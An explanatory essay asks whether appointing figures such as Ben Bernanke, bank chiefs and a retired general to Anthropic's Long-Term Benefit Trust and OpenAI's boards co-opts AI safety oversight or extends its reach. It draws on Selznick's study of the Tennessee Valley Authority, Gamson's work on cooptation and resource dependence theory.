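# Do board appointments co-opt AI safety oversight or extend its reach?

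## The bodies that oversee safety at AI companies and the dispute over their members

Anthropic and OpenAI have each given a group of people the formal task of putting safety or public benefit ahead of profit. At Anthropic, the group is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company but elect most of its directors. At OpenAI, the board of the company's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. These three are oversight bodies, meaning that they have a mandate to check an AI company's conduct on safety or public benefit. Seats on them, and on the company boards beside them, have gone to a retired general, two bank chiefs and a former head of the US central bank, among others. People who follow these companies disagree about whether such appointments co-opt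 safety oversight or extend its reach.

The central banker is Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 and received the 2022 Nobel Prize in economics for research on banks and financial crises. The Trust appointed him on July 9, 2026. Anthropic attributed the choice to his expertise, saying that advanced AI may disrupt labor markets and whole economies and that Bernanke had studied such shocks as an academic before managing one in office. The company expects him to help with its economic research and other work. Bernanke's concerns include white-collar jobs and financial risk from the boom in AI investment, according to *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic监督机构 将关注AI就业与金融风险* (2026), a short item by the Chinese business news service Yicai that draws on the Financial Times.

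The Next Web's *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008* (2026) contains a case for seeing Bernanke's appointment as a gain for the trustees and a case for seeing it as a gain for the company's image. Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, had alarmed regulators, who were watching it for threats to the banking system, and Anthropic was also building up its business on Wall Street. A company in that position has an obvious use for a former Fed chair's credibility. The trustees can use it too, because managers who ignore Bernanke risk more damage to their reputation than managers who ignore someone unknown outside the field. The two readings are compatible, which is part of the difficulty in judging the appointment, since the same standing with regulators and the press serves both purposes.

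Regulators and banks are constituencies, meaning outside groups whose support or tolerance the company needs. Sociologists call it cooptation when an organization brings outsiders into its leadership to reduce a threat from them or win their support. Bernanke fits that description only loosely, because he left the Fed twelve years before his appointment and the existing trustees chose him, so he does not represent any bank or regulator on the Trust. Any influence the financial world has on the Trust through him will come more from his habits of thought and his acquaintances than from instructions.

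### Directors, trustees and their duties

Shareholders own a corporation and elect its board of directors, which picks the chief executive, oversees management and makes the largest decisions. The board can hand a subject such as audits, pay or safety to a committee of a few directors. Each director owes a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally in the organization's interest and to decide with care. In a business corporation that usually means the shareholders' financial interest, while in a nonprofit it means the charitable mission.

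The public usually has little influence over a company's board. Anthropic noted in its 2023 explanation of the Trust's design that only shareholders may elect, remove or sue directors, and that directors often receive part of their pay in stock. People who neither own shares nor do business with the company have none of these ways to influence directors, even if a dangerous AI system would harm them.

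A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Its directors must balance that purpose against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company both have this legal form. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, gives its purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that the form allows directors to put the public first but doesn't make them answerable to the public. Much therefore depends on who else can hire and fire directors.

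### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

A trustee holds property under the terms of a trust, usually for the good of named beneficiaries. Anthropic's trustees hold a special class of the company's shares for a purpose that matches the company's own. The shares have almost no financial value, but they carry the right to elect and remove four of the company's seven directors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public* on the day the company's stock began trading. In practice, the founders can fill the other three seats, because an entity that belongs to Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

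The Trust has room for five trustees and had four after Bernanke joined. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, has a background in global health. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a defense and foreign policy think tank, and Anthropic tied his appointment to the growing overlap between AI and geopolitical risk. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom the Trust appointed in January 2026, is a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Only Shah remains from the five founding trustees of 2023. They included Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the share prospectus, the widely read AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body."

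The trustees advise the directors and executives but do not manage anything themselves. They may request company information, within limits described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who helped draft the arrangement. Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy. It said a suitable task would be making sure that the leadership has reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks. The Trust therefore has only indirect influence over the release of a particular model, because it picks the directors, who supervise the executives. The board's own role in a release is also loosely defined. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for deferring to the board on such a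 decision.

### The OpenAI Foundation and its committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025, after reviews by the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it reorganized the subsidiary as a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which then held 26% of the company's equity, slightly less than Microsoft. Despite this minority stake, the Foundation controls OpenAI Group through special voting rights that let it appoint every director and replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

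The Foundation's board had eight members in June 2026 and has since added three. Most of them also sit on the company's board, so the people checking the business are largely the people directing it. OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance." Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors with seats on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." California and Delaware tried to contain the problem. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), directors on both boards must take yearly training in the separate duties they owe to each, and the company's board may consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds a requirement that at least two Foundation directors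 be off the company's board within a year.

One of those two is Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, it could only make recommendations, and its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would review. Fortune (2024) reported that by September Kolter had become chair and the committee could delay a launch. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer. Since the 2025 agreements, the committee can also halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.

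The committee is therefore much more directly involved in releases than Anthropic's trustees are, though it does not make the first decision. Under OpenAI's internal safety rules, a staff group recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano, who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees, to the committee. He became the second Foundation director without a seat on the company's board, which he attends as a non-voting observer.

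### Companies without such a body

As of 2025, Google, Meta and xAI had no separate oversight body like the Trust or the Foundation. Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google, are conventional listed corporations whose founders hold shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a majority at Alphabet. Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, relies on review councils made up of its own staff. Meta funds an Oversight Board of outside experts, but that board reviews decisions by Facebook and Instagram to remove posts or leave them up, and it has no power over AI models. Elon Musk's xAI started in 2023 as a public benefit corporation and dropped that status the next year. An influential outsider could still join the board of any of these companies or advise it.

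### Three kinds of seat

A seat on an oversight body, a seat on an AI company's board and an advisory post involve very different work, though news reports tend to describe all such appointments as someone "joining" the company or its board.

Bernanke sits on the Trust, an oversight body, but not on Anthropic's board, so he can vote on the choice of directors but not on company business. The Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board, where he does vote on company business. The trustees can remove him.

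New directors at OpenAI often join the boards of the nonprofit foundation and the company at the same time. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, who founded the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, would join both boards. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interpreted the appointments as preparation for a stock market listing, possibly in 2027. If that is right, the company's business needs determined who joined the board of the nonprofit that controls it. This matters even if neither banker joins the Safety and Security Committee, because the committee belongs to the board on which they now vote.

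Advisers have no vote. In November 2026 OpenAI made Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, its Senior Counselor for National Security Modernization, to advise its leadership and help staff understand what security institutions need. Someone in that post may have the chief executive's attention and a lot of influence over policy, but cannot block a decision. An advisory council is a group of such advisers, and a company can easily create or dissolve one. Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it in early April, after employees protested against one of its members.

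### Three hypotheses about an appointment

Supporters of these appointments expect them to extend the oversight body's reach, meaning its ability to learn of, influence or stop decisions that affect safety. Critics expect redirection, meaning a lasting change in what the body attends to or treats as its purpose while its written mandate stays the same. An appointment may also change nothing. Someone with access to the body's records would find different evidence under each of these three hypotheses after the new member arrived.

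| What to look at | Reach grows | Redirection | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Safety findings arrive earlier and in more detail | More arrives on the constituency's concerns, and no more on other dangers | As before |
| Advice | Managers accept more of it, including advice that costs money | Managers accept what also suits the constituency | As before |
| Decisions | The body delays or alters more unsafe releases | The body steps in mainly over risks to the constituency | As before, often meaning never |
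| Agenda | Old subjects keep their time when new ones come in | The constituency's subjects crowd out others for good | As before |
| Risk thresholds | They hold or become stricter | They move toward what the constituency prefers | As before |

Appointments can redirect oversight without making it laxer. Banks, for example, have good reason to want strict limits on a model that can hack into them. If the trustees were to press Anthropic's directors for tougher tests of hacking ability after Bernanke's arrival, the Trust might have extended its reach, but it might equally have begun to see safety as a matter of financial stability. To tell which had happened, one would need to know how much attention the Trust still gave to subjects that bankers seldom raise, such as whether a model deceives the people testing it. An oversight body could also gain reach over one danger while losing interest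 in another, and then both sides would be partly right.

Some critics defend the third possibility. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the OpenAI nonprofit's control over the company "is illusory," because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay that predates the 2026 share prospectus, raised a similar doubt about Anthropic because its stockholders could apparently override the trustees. If these critics are right, it makes little difference who the members are. OpenAI's history gives them some support. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman, but he returned within days after employees and investors revolted. D'Angelo is the only member of that board who still has a seat, according to Inside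 Philanthropy. The episode is weaker evidence about safety oversight in particular, since an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns.

Weissman's argument has a gap, however, because a committee that persuades managers to fix a model before any vote leaves no more public trace than one that does nothing. Aprill pointed out that the law requires these companies to publish very little about how they govern themselves. The timing of appointments is also unreliable evidence, since a company recruits bankers when a stock listing is near, and the listing would change what the board discusses whoever sat on it. Better evidence would be a particular decision that someone could trace to the new member's knowledge, contacts or goals.

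## What cooptation means and how it changed the Tennessee Valley Authority

In the early 1940s, the American sociologist Philip Selznick looked for decisions of that kind at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that Congress created in 1933 to build dams, sell electricity and develop the Tennessee River valley. He reported the results in an article, *Foundations of the Theory of Organization* (1948), and a book, *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). The book's definition of cooptation, which Betz (1964) quotes in *Philip Selznick*, spread well beyond sociology. It covers seats in an organization's "policy determining structure" as well as in its leadership. It doesn't specify whether the newcomers or the organization will be changed by the other, and Selznick found both kinds of change at the TVA.

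### The bargain with the farm colleges

President Franklin Roosevelt had wide ambitions for the agency. VCU Libraries' *The Tennessee Valley Authority* lists conservation, the regulation of electric utilities, regional planning, farm development and better lives for the poor among the interests the agency served.

The valley's farm organizations had reasons to resist the Tennessee Valley Authority. They disliked federal interference in Southern agriculture, and the political scientist Markus Holdo, in *Participatory Spaces Under Urban Capitalism* (2024), adds that they defended racial segregation partly by opposing large federal projects. They also had far better local connections than the new agency. The land-grant colleges, state institutions founded with the help of federal land grants, taught agriculture and employed county agents to advise farmers. These agents worked closely with the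 American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby largely controlled by prosperous farmers. Any partner of the colleges therefore had to deal with the Farm Bureau too.

The partnership began at the top of the agency. Roosevelt appointed three directors to share executive authority equally. Harcourt Morgan was president of the University of Tennessee and had been its dean of agriculture, according to Invention & Technology's *Crisis Behind The TVA*. David Lilienthal cared most about public electric power. According to the encyclopedia article *Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA)*, the two agreed that the agency would run all its farm programs in cooperation with the land-grant colleges, and that Harcourt Morgan would control those programs. The third director, chairman Arthur Morgan (no relation), had alienated Harcourt Morgan and was feuding with Lilienthal over power policy.

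The TVA got trusted staff in the counties without building its own field service, and the colleges got federal money and fertilizer to distribute. Ball set out the colleges' own appraisal of the arrangement in *Study of the work of the land-grant colleges in the Tennessee Valley*, first issued in 1938, and referred to its "mutual advantages."

### Land, fertilizer and poorer farmers

By Selznick's account, the TVA's agricultural staff came largely from the colleges and saw protecting those colleges as part of their job. Their influence is clearest in the agency's land policy. The TVA first planned to own a broad strip of land around its reservoirs so that it could control erosion and open the shore to the public. The agricultural staff wanted as much land as possible to stay in private hands. They gradually prevailed, and the agency moved toward buying little more than the reservoirs required.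 Private owners then kept any value the new lakes added to adjoining land.

Fertilizer is a harder case. The TVA moved its program from nitrates to phosphates, but this doesn't require a political explanation, because soil scientists had judged that the valley needed phosphate most to grow grass and legumes. The way the TVA distributed the phosphate gives Selznick more support. *Scientists of the Soil*, the agency's own history of the program, recounts that the TVA gave phosphate to selected farmers who agreed to change how they used their land, for instance by leaving some of it as grass or woodland instead of planting it all in cash crops. Farmers with few acres could rarely afford that, and tenants often had no right to decide. Selznick also found that the program ran through the white land-grant colleges and passed over the Black ones.

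Poorer farmers lost in a second way. Another federal agency, the Farm Security Administration, lent money to tenants and struggling farmers, and the Farm Bureau fought it. Selznick found that the TVA's agricultural staff kept their distance from that agency and tried to keep the federal Soil Conservation Service out of the valley. The TVA, itself a New Deal agency, had thus sided with the Farm Bureau against other New Deal agencies. This is a clear example of redirection because nobody had rewritten the TVA's mandate.

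Selznick could compare the agency's early policies with its later ones and identify the people who had argued for the change, which is much stronger evidence than a list of the directors' former employers. But he had no similar agency that worked without the colleges to compare it with, so he couldn't rule out that the Farm Bureau, which had influence in Congress, might have forced the same retreat from outside.

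The TVA did resist some powerful outsiders. Senator Kenneth McKellar of Tennessee spent years pressing it to hand out jobs as political favors, but TIME's *TVA's Triumph* reports that it kept hiring by merit. McKellar was powerful in the Senate but controlled no department inside the TVA. This one comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that the colleges' position inside the TVA mattered, as well as their strength outside it.

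### Formal and informal cooptation

Selznick distinguished two kinds of cooptation at the TVA. In formal cooptation, an organization gives outsiders visible positions without real power, mainly to gain legitimacy. The TVA did this with local farmers' associations, which by 1949 served 115 of the valley's 125 counties and mainly bought and handled fertilizer. Members helped carry out a program whose terms other people had set. They shared what Selznick, quoted by Holdo, called "the responsibility for power rather than power itself."

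Informal cooptation gives a powerful outside group real influence over policy, and Selznick's main example was the TVA's dealings with the colleges. Organizations have good reason to keep such arrangements quiet. If the TVA had announced that the colleges and their allies now decided its farm policy, it would have weakened its claim to act for the whole public. Lilienthal instead praised the agency's local partnerships as grass-roots democracy. Asterisk's *The First Prophet of Abundance* argues that his book on the TVA, *Democracy on the March*, presented the agency's "self-serving compromises as visionary ideals." This language was applied to both the farmers' associations and the colleges, although only the colleges could change a policy. Titles are therefore a poor guide to which kind of cooptation has occurred.

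Selznick's explanation of why sharing real power changes an organization starts from the observation that leaders can't run one by command alone. They need consent, which they obtain through concessions and commitments. In Betz's summary of the theory, control and consent therefore become inseparable in a stable organization. The people through whom an organization acts also have purposes of their own, and each commitment to them limits its later choices. Once the TVA depended on the colleges' county agents, it could not work with the Farm Security Administration without offending a partner it had no way to replace.

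The effect can outlast the original bargain. The agency hires people who share the partner's outlook, and its staff eventually stop seeing the partner's preferences as outside pressure. *Organizational Actors, Character, and Selznick’s Theory of Organizations* (2015) calls the result an organization's character, which reflects its commitments to particular constituencies and guides its leaders' later decisions.

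Some evidence supports Selznick's theory beyond the TVA. *Desperately Seeking Selznick* used five years of performance data from 500 organizations to study the networks in which public bodies work. The data supported the claim that members of such a network can bias an organization's actions toward its better-off clients. Selznick saw the same bias in the TVA's farm programs.

### Which side changes the other

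Later writers have tended to focus on one half of the TVA story. In Holdo's account, the agency tamed outsiders who were likely to cause trouble by bringing them into its planning, and they came to feel that the project was theirs. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) similarly describes cooptation as a way for leaders to maintain their own power while inviting others to share it. *Missing in Action* (2015) instead stresses Selznick's concern with interest groups that divert an organization from its goals.

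The TVA fits both descriptions, because each side got what it wanted on a different subject. The agency built its dams and sold its electricity with less opposition from farm interests, who in return got much of the farm policy they wanted. An AI company that seats a banker could make a similar exchange, in which regulators are more patient with the company and its oversight body spends more time on the security of banks.

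### Gamson's table and an invented advocate

The sociologist William Gamson studied cooptation from the challengers' side. *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) followed 53 American groups that challenged those in power between 1800 and 1945. As Giugni (1994) explains in *The outcomes of social movements*, Gamson asked whether each group's opponents accepted it as "a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests" and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages during the challenge or its aftermath. Of the four possible outcomes, cooptation is acceptance without new advantages.

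Suppose a safety advocate named Hannah Brandt campaigns for AI companies to let outside experts test their models before release. One company has always refused.

| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptance** | *Full response:* Brandt joins the board and the testers get access | *Cooptation:* Brandt joins the board and the testers still have no access |
| **No acceptance** | *Preemption:* the company keeps Brandt out but lets the testers in | *Collapse:* the company keeps both out |

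The advantages have to reach the people Brandt campaigns for, so her fee, her stock and her new access to the chief executive don't count. The seat by itself doesn't amount to acceptance either, because a company could appoint her for her legal training and keep dismissing her campaign.

Gamson's table works less well for the appointments that worry critics of AI companies. If a general joins an oversight body and the military then gets the policy it wants, this counts as a full response in the table, the best outcome for the challenger. Someone who wants independent safety oversight might call it redirection. Selznick's informal cooptation also counts as a full response, since the farm colleges won both acceptance and advantages. Holdo, who uses Gamson's definition, concludes that informal cooptation is not really cooptation. The disagreement is partly about a word, but it can cause confusion.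 People who say that safety advocates have been co-opted usually mean that the advocates got too little, while the fear about a general or a banker is that the newcomer's constituency got too much.

### Colignon's history of the TVA

Critics had accused Selznick of treating the organization as if it were a creature with its own needs since at least 1964, when Betz reported the charge. In *Power Plays* (1997), the sociologist Richard Colignon returned to the historical record and explained the TVA's development through conflict. The book follows the TVA from its beginnings in a First World War munitions plant until it became the country's largest electric utility. It attributes this development to the maneuvers of a policy network amid the Depression, New Deal politics, competing ideologies and the promise of electricity. David Strang, who reviewed the book, took its thesis to be that organizations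 are "better understood as contested political struggles" than as things in their own right.

In Selznick's theory, the TVA gave the colleges power over its farm programs because it needed their support to survive in the valley. An explanation based on conflict would begin with the feud among the three directors. Lilienthal needed a second vote against Arthur Morgan, and Harcourt Morgan, the third director, would value control of the farm programs. Roosevelt dismissed Arthur Morgan in 1938, leaving the other two in the stronger position. Either motive could have led to the same policy on reservoir land.

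If organizations yield to outsiders because they need them, one could predict the effect of an appointment from what the company needs. If alliances among leaders matter more, two companies with the same needs could appoint similar people and get opposite results, depending on who inside wanted the newcomer's vote. The TVA's record is compatible with a mixture of the two explanations, since Harcourt Morgan would have been a much less useful ally without the colleges' support.

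### When inclusion does not co-opt

Holdo raises a different challenge by questioning whether leaders even want to co-opt their critics. A co-opted critic soon loses credibility and can no longer lend any to the leaders. Holdo's main example is Tamarod, an Egyptian youth movement that supported the military's return to power in 2013. It later applauded the new government's ban on another youth group, and after that nobody could take it for an independent voice for democracy.

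Leaders who need legitimacy may therefore do better to keep their critics independent. Holdo calls this conditional cooperation and expects it when the two sides' interests overlap on a particular policy, or when leaders have so little public trust that they need someone else to vouch for them. In *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*, Holdo and Bengtsson describe the aim as "mutually assured autonomy."

President Lyndon Johnson and Martin Luther King Jr. are an example of leaders with overlapping interests. Johnson had won 94% of the Black vote in 1964, and King pointed out that in the Southern states Johnson lost, fewer than 40% of Black residents had registered to vote. Both men wanted a voting rights law, though they disagreed about when to pass it. King worked with the president while continuing to organize marches, and later opposed him over the Vietnam War. In Rosario, Argentina, the problem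 was distrust. After the 2001 financial crisis, the mayor invited residents to help decide how to spend part of the city's budget. Participants could restore some trust in the government only as long as their neighbors saw them as working for the neighborhood.

If Holdo is right, a company that wants the public to trust its oversight body has a selfish reason to let members disagree with the company. But the argument is weaker for a board than for a protest movement. King and the Rosario residents had supporters who could watch what they did and withdraw their backing, whereas board members mostly work in private and rarely have followers to answer to.

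Holdo offers these cases as illustrations, not as a test, and accepts that schemes like Rosario's often end in cooptation. The claim that cooptation is rare rests partly on Gamson's data, in which only five of the 53 groups met the definition. That figure probably understates how common cooptation is, because the 53 include groups that never won acceptance and so could not have been co-opted. Giugni also reports criticism of the number of trade unions in Gamson's sample and of the difficulty of linking the outcomes to what the groups did.

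### What would refute the charge

The charge that Brandt was co-opted after joining the board is meaningful only if it rules out some outcomes in advance. Otherwise, a determined critic could take her silence as proof that the company had tamed her, a small victory as proof that it had bought her off, and her resignation as proof that it had never listened.

The charge that the company tamed Brandt would fail if the company, to its own real disadvantage, gave outside testers the access it had refused before she joined the board, and if records showed that her arguments changed its decision. One would also have to rule out other causes, such as a new law or a public scandal. This is a serious problem because Jack Goldstone's reanalysis of Gamson's data, which Giugni describes, found that the timing of the groups' success had nothing to do with their organization or tactics. Goldstone attributed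 it to national crises. If the testers got access a month after a disastrous accident, Brandt's presence on the board might have made no difference.

A charge of redirection has to be tested against other evidence, because the constituency's success is what the critic fears. The charge would fail if the oversight body's other work kept its priority and the body ruled against the constituency when their interests conflicted. Selznick's case would have been much weaker if the TVA had bought its strip of reservoir land over the colleges' objections, or worked with the Farm Security Administration despite the Farm Bureau's opposition.

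Agreement between an oversight body and a constituency proves little about whether the body has been co-opted, because they may want the same thing. The evidence has to come from conflicts between them, which can take years to appear. The TVA did not reverse its land policy in the first months of its partnership with the colleges, so it is too early to conclude anything from the first few months of Bernanke's term as a trustee.

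## Why organizations give seats to those they depend on

Selznick explained the Tennessee Valley Authority's bargain with the farm colleges by arguing that it could not do without them. In the 1970s two organization theorists, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, developed this kind of explanation into a general theory called resource dependence. They argued that whoever controls what an organization needs can shape its conduct, and that its leaders try to manage this dependence, sometimes by giving those who control the resource a seat on the board. The theory offers a reason why an AI company might want a banker or a general on its board. But Pfeffer and Salancik wanted to explain how organizations survive, so drawing a prediction about safety oversight from their theory requires a further step.

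### Emerson's rule

Pfeffer and Salancik took their account of power from the sociologist Richard Emerson. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to calling people or groups powerful without specifying over whom, since someone who dominates one acquaintance may defer to another. On this view power belongs to a relationship, and the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A:

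P(A over B) = D(B on A)

Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants something that A can provide or block, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. For example, a home builder depends heavily on a lender if the builder badly wants the loan and no other lender will offer one. Emerson did not give a formula for combining the two factors, which he considered a matter for research.

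The rule also applies in the other direction, so the builder may have power over the lender. Even when the two depend on each other equally, each can influence the other a great deal. Power can also exist without being used. A lender who has never made a demand may still be able to make one successfully, so a lack of visible conflict between a company and an outside group doesn't prove that the group lacks power.

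Emerson expected unequal relationships to be unstable and described four changes that would make them more equal. The weaker side can learn to want less of what the stronger side provides, find it elsewhere, or join with others so that the stronger side has fewer alternatives. It can also give the stronger side status, which makes the relationship more valuable to that side. Prestige works well because many recipients value it highly and the giver loses little by granting it. A board seat confers prestige too, but it comes with a vote, so the giver can lose much more than it would by granting a title.

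The weaker side may instead adapt without changing the inequality. In what Emerson called cost reduction, people change their own values so that the other side's demands hurt less, but they remain just as vulnerable to the next demand. Something like this may have happened to the TVA's staff. An oversight body could likewise adopt a constituency's priorities while the company remains just as dependent on that constituency.

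### What makes a resource critical

In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Pfeffer and Salancik applied these ideas to companies, hospitals and other organizations. They judged a resource's importance partly by its share of everything the organization buys or sells, and partly by whether the organization could keep working without it. Electricity is a small expense for most offices, but few could operate for long without it. Dependence on an important resource grows if only a few others control it. A regulator can gain this control without owning the resource, by making and enforcing rules about its use.

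Even a very dependent organization doesn't obey every demand. Pfeffer and Salancik thought it was most likely to comply when it knew what the outsider wanted and could do it, the outsider could check the result, and the demand did not conflict with those of others it needed. Large companies often face such conflicts. In *More than a Metaphor*, Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013) considered this the theory's most distinctive insight and complained that later researchers had mostly neglected it. An AI company might have investors who want an early release and a regulator who wants more testing. Giving one of them a seat could make it harder to satisfy the other.

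A tie between boards can supply four things:

- **Advice:** a director who has run a bank can explain how lenders are likely to judge the company's plans.
- **Information:** the company may learn of a supplier's or an agency's intentions earlier than its competitors do.
- **Support:** an outside organization with a representative on the board has more reason to want the company to survive.
- **Legitimacy:** a respected director can make investors, customers or officials more willing to trust the company.

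As Wry and colleagues point out, Pfeffer and Salancik thought legitimacy mattered mainly when whoever conferred it also controlled information or material resources. By that standard, a famous scientist's endorsement would matter less to an AI company than the good opinion of a regulator who could delay its products.

The company gives up some of its freedom in return for these benefits, an exchange that Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, call "trading sovereignty for support." They summarize the theory as advice for managers to choose the least constraining arrangement that reduces uncertainty and dependence. A company can find another supplier or join a trade association without giving up any votes. A joint venture ties it more closely to its partner, a board seat is riskier still, and a merger is the most constraining option. Managers who follow this advice will offer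 a seat only when less constraining options look inadequate.

Pfeffer and Salancik also expected power inside an organization to go to the people who could best handle its most pressing dependence. If a company urgently needed a government's approval, a new director who could help get it might also gain influence over unrelated decisions that affect safety, such as when to release a model.

### Power imbalance and mutual dependence

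Pfeffer and Salancik wrote about "interdependence" without separating power imbalance, the difference between two organizations' dependence on each other, from mutual dependence, the sum of the two. These can vary independently, and *Power Imbalance, Mutual Dependence, and Constraint Absorption* (Casciaro and Piskorski, 2005) proposed measuring both.

Suppose an AI lab buys 90% of its chips from one supplier and could replace a third of them within a year. Without the supplier, the lab would lose 60% of its chips, so its dependence on the supplier is 60. The supplier sells 25% of its output to the lab but could resell three-fifths of that to other customers. Without the lab, the supplier would lose 10% of its sales, so its dependence on the lab is 10. By Emerson's rule, the supplier's power over the lab is 60 and the lab's power over the supplier is 10.

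The lab could respond by finding a second supplier, so that it would lose only 30% of its chips if the first stopped supplying it. It could also give one of the first supplier's executives a board seat instead. If that supplier then designs its chips around the lab's software and can no longer resell any of them, its dependence on the lab rises to 25.

| | Lab's dependence | Supplier's dependence | Power imbalance | Mutual dependence |
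|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At the start | 60 | 10 | 50 | 70 |
| After finding a second supplier | 30 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| After the board seat and custom chips | 60 | 25 | 35 | 85 |

Both responses reduce the imbalance, but the board seat ties the lab more closely to its supplier, while a second supplier loosens that relationship. The lab still needs its supplier as much as it did before giving up the seat, though it has more bargaining power. That added power depends on the custom chips. If the supplier accepted the seat and changed nothing else, the lab would have given away a vote and still faced an imbalance of 50.

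The supplier might also turn the offer down. Casciaro and Piskorski studied mergers between American public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000. Mutual dependence made mergers more likely, while power imbalance made them less likely. A plausible reason is that the stronger side already gets good terms and sees little to gain from a deal. If board seats work similarly, companies will find it hardest to co-opt the outsiders who have the most power over them.

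The stronger side has one reason to accept a more equal relationship. In *When More Power Makes You Worse Off*, Piskorski and Casciaro (2006) argued that when two sides need each other a lot, an unequal relationship feels unfair and they trade less often. The stronger side then gets a larger share of a smaller total and can end up worse off than an equal partner would. Profit rates in American industries from 1977 to 1992 supported this prediction.

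### Who sat on the boards of companies and hospitals

Pfeffer tested the link between dependence and board seats before writing the book with Salancik. *Size and Composition of Corporate Boards of Directors* (1972) examined 80 randomly chosen American companies outside the financial sector. Pfeffer reasoned that a company's needs should predict who sits on its board. Companies that relied more on borrowed money tended to have a larger share of outside directors, those who were not also managers. Pfeffer then used the companies' circumstances to estimate how many outside directors each should have. The companies furthest from their estimates tended to do worse than others in their industries.

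*Size, Composition, and Function of Hospital Boards of Directors* (1973) applied the same reasoning to 57 hospitals in a large Midwestern state. Hospitals that depended on private donations tended to choose board members who could raise money and had influence in the community, while those with more government funding put more weight on knowledge of how to run a hospital. Hospitals whose boards suited their sources of funding were better at attracting resources. Pfeffer found a similar pattern among electric utilities, which before deregulation had more outsiders on their boards than unregulated companies did. He attributed this to a wish to co-opt influential local people rather than to a greater need to supervise managers.

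These results fit the theory, but they can't establish that dependence caused the appointments. A company in financial trouble might borrow more and also appoint outsiders because its lenders or shareholders insist. Pfeffer also judged success by profits or resources, so the studies provide little evidence about whether the directors supervised managers well.

Much of the other early evidence compared whole industries, but a pattern among groups may be absent, or even reversed, among their members. Davis and Cobb illustrate this with the 2008 presidential election. More than 90% of Black voters supported Barack Obama, yet states with a larger share of Black residents did not give him a larger share of their votes. Pfeffer and Salancik had reported that competitors shared directors more often in industries where a few large companies dominated. But American law had banned competitors from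 sharing directors since 1914, and Davis and Cobb could find no true competitors that did so. The industry categories were so broad that the drug company Merck and the paint maker Sherwin-Williams counted as competitors.

Companies also became less willing to use board seats this way. By the 1990s, according to Davis and Cobb, they rarely shared directors with their major suppliers, major customers or banks. Executives disliked the idea of co-opting a supplier with a seat because directors owe loyalty to the company they serve. A chip supplier's executive could hardly help a lab bargain for cheaper chips without being disloyal to one side. Retired generals and former central bankers have fewer such conflicts and may bring many of the same contacts, which might make them more attractive than serving officials or executives.

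Other researchers have confirmed part of the original claim. *Affiliated Directors* examined directors who had business ties to the large American corporations on whose boards they sat. It found that most were not "puppets of management" and that companies had appointed them to meet specific strategic needs. But it found no systematic relation between the type of director and the company's performance. Wry and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the wider literature. Tests had supported most of the theory's predictions, with equivocal results only for boards. Researchers had disputed Pfeffer and Salancik's account of which companies would seek shared directors, but had supported the idea that a board's membership reflects what the company depends on.

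### What 147 studies found together

*Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory* (Drees and Heugens, 2013) combined the results of many such studies. The published abstract reports 157 tests, while the accepted manuscript covers 147 studies, seven of them unpublished. The analysis included board interlocks, which form when a director or executive of one organization sits on another's board, along with alliances, joint ventures, mergers and the purchase of resources to build up a company's own capabilities.

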